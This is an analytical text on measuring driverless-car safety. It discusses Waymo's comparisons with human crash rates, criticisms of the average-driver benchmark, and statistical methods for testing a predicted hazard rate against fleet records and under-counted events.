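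*Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) provides the closest public evidence on braking for other vehicles. It covers driverless crashes reported by all companies. In the more severe rear-end crashes, the driverless car hit the vehicle ahead about once for every eight times another vehicle hit it from behind (a ratio of 0.121, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.05 to 0.23). Human drivers strike and are struck equally often. The low ratio suggests that the driverless cars rarely fail to brake for a vehicle ahead, but it is a ratio of crashes, so engineers cannot convert it into a miss rate per approach.

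The rate also covers all software versions together, because Waymo pools the miles from every release to avoid the less certain results that smaller groups would give. The company states that its crash data do not establish whether a new release is safe enough, and that it decides this through its safety case. This is the right approach, since a release that went out last week accounts for almost none of the 271 million miles.

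In a new city, a fleet may not have driven enough miles to show that it has fewer serious crashes than human drivers. Waymo's table shows a 100 per cent reduction in serious-injury crashes in Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet with the human rate would have a 15 per cent chance of having none. The comparison also leaves out freeways, so the published rates do not cover the driving that led to the construction-zone recall.

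### Is the average human the right comparison?

*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) criticises industry comparisons with the average human driver because that average includes people who are drunk, tired or on the phone, and many older cars without modern safety technology. An automated car could beat that average and still drive less safely than a sober, attentive person in a new car.

Waymo replies that it uses the average to measure how its service changes the safety of existing traffic. It adds that nobody can calculate the crash rate of sober, attentive drivers because nobody knows how many miles they drive. The effect of newer cars is easier to isolate. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarises a study of insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles. Injury claims were 92 per cent below those of all drivers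 and 90 per cent below those of drivers in recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

The objection about drunk and distracted drivers is stronger, but excluding those drivers would have to account for a very large gap. If careful drivers had half the average injury-crash rate, the expected number of injury crashes would fall from 1,024 to 512, and Waymo's 183 would still be 64 per cent lower. Careful drivers would need a rate more than 80 per cent below the average to match Waymo's.

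Waymo assumes that 32 per cent of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to police and raises the human figure to account for them. Without this correction, the expected number of injury crashes would be about 696 and the reduction 74 per cent. The comparison of airbag crashes needs no such correction and shows a reduction of 82 per cent.

Empty cars also lower the injury figures, because they have no occupants to injure. Jang found that 28 per cent of driverless crashes in the comparison involved an injury, against 66 per cent of human ones. Among driverless crashes with a passenger on board, the share was 44 per cent, so empty cars account for about 42 per cent of the gap between the driverless and human shares. Waymo responds that its count includes people outside the car and that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside. The airbag result makes it unlikely that empty seats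 explain most of the overall reduction.

### Comparing the prediction with the record

To test its prediction, a company has to count the same events that it predicted, which a comparison with a human benchmark does not do. Suppose it estimated 10⁻⁴ hazardous behaviours per hour before release. A hundred cars that each drive ten hours a day will drive 100,000 hours in 100 days, so the company should expect 10 hazardous behaviours in that time.

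If the true rate is 10⁻⁴, the Poisson probability of 25 or more events is about one in 21,000, so a count of 25 would refute the estimate. A count of 8 would be consistent with it, since 8 or fewer events would occur a third of the time. But 8 events would not prove that the rate is below 10⁻⁴, because at 95 per cent confidence it could be as high as 1.4 × 10⁻⁴. The company would need four or fewer events to show that, while 16 or more would be evidence against the estimate at the 5 per cent level. A count of 5 to 15 would be inconclusive.

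The company can also combine the count with its earlier evidence. Say it passed the stopping rule with 30,000 hours of testing and no events. With a uniform prior, the average estimate of the rate is

(events + 1) / hours

which is 1/30,000, or 3.3 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, with a 95 per cent upper limit of 10⁻⁴. If the fleet then records 8 events in 100,000 hours, the estimate rises to 9/130,000, or 6.9 × 10⁻⁵, and the limit to 1.1 × 10⁻⁴. With 25 events the estimate is 2 × 10⁻⁴, and the probability that the rate is below 10⁻⁴ falls from 95 per cent to about 0.1 per cent.

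However, a company that sees 25 events should not average them with its test results. At that rate, the 30,000 test hours should have contained 7 or 8 events, and the chance of seeing none would have been about one in 1,800. The test routes were probably easier than the streets where the cars now drive, or the software has changed since the tests. In either case, the test hours are poor evidence about the cars now on the road.

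An estimate built from triggering conditions makes the error easier to find. The safety case for low sun assumed 0.0092 encounters per hour and a failure in 1 per cent of them, or 920 encounters and about 9 failures in 100,000 hours. If the fleet records 25 failures in 2,500 encounters over that time, the detector fails at the same rate as in the staged tests, but the condition is more common than in the recordings. If it records 25 failures in 920 encounters, the failure rate is 2.7 per cent and the staged tests were too easy. A narrower operational design domain would help in both cases, but only the second result shows that the staged tests need to change.

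### Events that nobody counts

The company could also get the reassuring count of 8 if 25 hazardous behaviours occurred and it noticed only a third of them. Near misses are much easier to overlook than crashes with injuries. Like the indicator for late detection, the count leaves out any pedestrian the car never detects, unless the car hits them.

Official crash data have gaps too. NHTSA believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have caused crashes in poor visibility to be under-reported. The data also omit cars that passed school buses without hitting anyone, since there was no crash to report. Teoh and colleagues note that NHTSA raised the threshold for reporting minor crashes in June 2025, so a fall in reports after that date may reflect the new rule rather than safer cars.

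The wording of reports can also bias the analysis, because the companies write them. Jang had a language model read the crash descriptions and identify which vehicle struck the other. The recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle in 26 crashes, but the model identified it as the striking vehicle in only seven of them. Jang therefore used the recorded contact points for the main result. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues more broadly that data gathered for compliance or incident reporting support safety comparisons only with additional assumptions.

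A company can estimate how many hazardous behaviours its count misses by comparing two sources. Suppose its cars' logs contain 8, complaints from passengers and the public reveal 10, and 4 appear in both. The logs then include 4 of the 10 in the complaints, or 40 per cent. If they include the same share of all hazardous behaviours, the total is 8 / 0.4, or 20, which casts doubt on a prediction of 10. The calculation assumes that the two sources are independent. However, if a car never registered a pedestrian, and the pedestrian did not realise how close it came, the event would appear in neither source, so the true total is probably higher.
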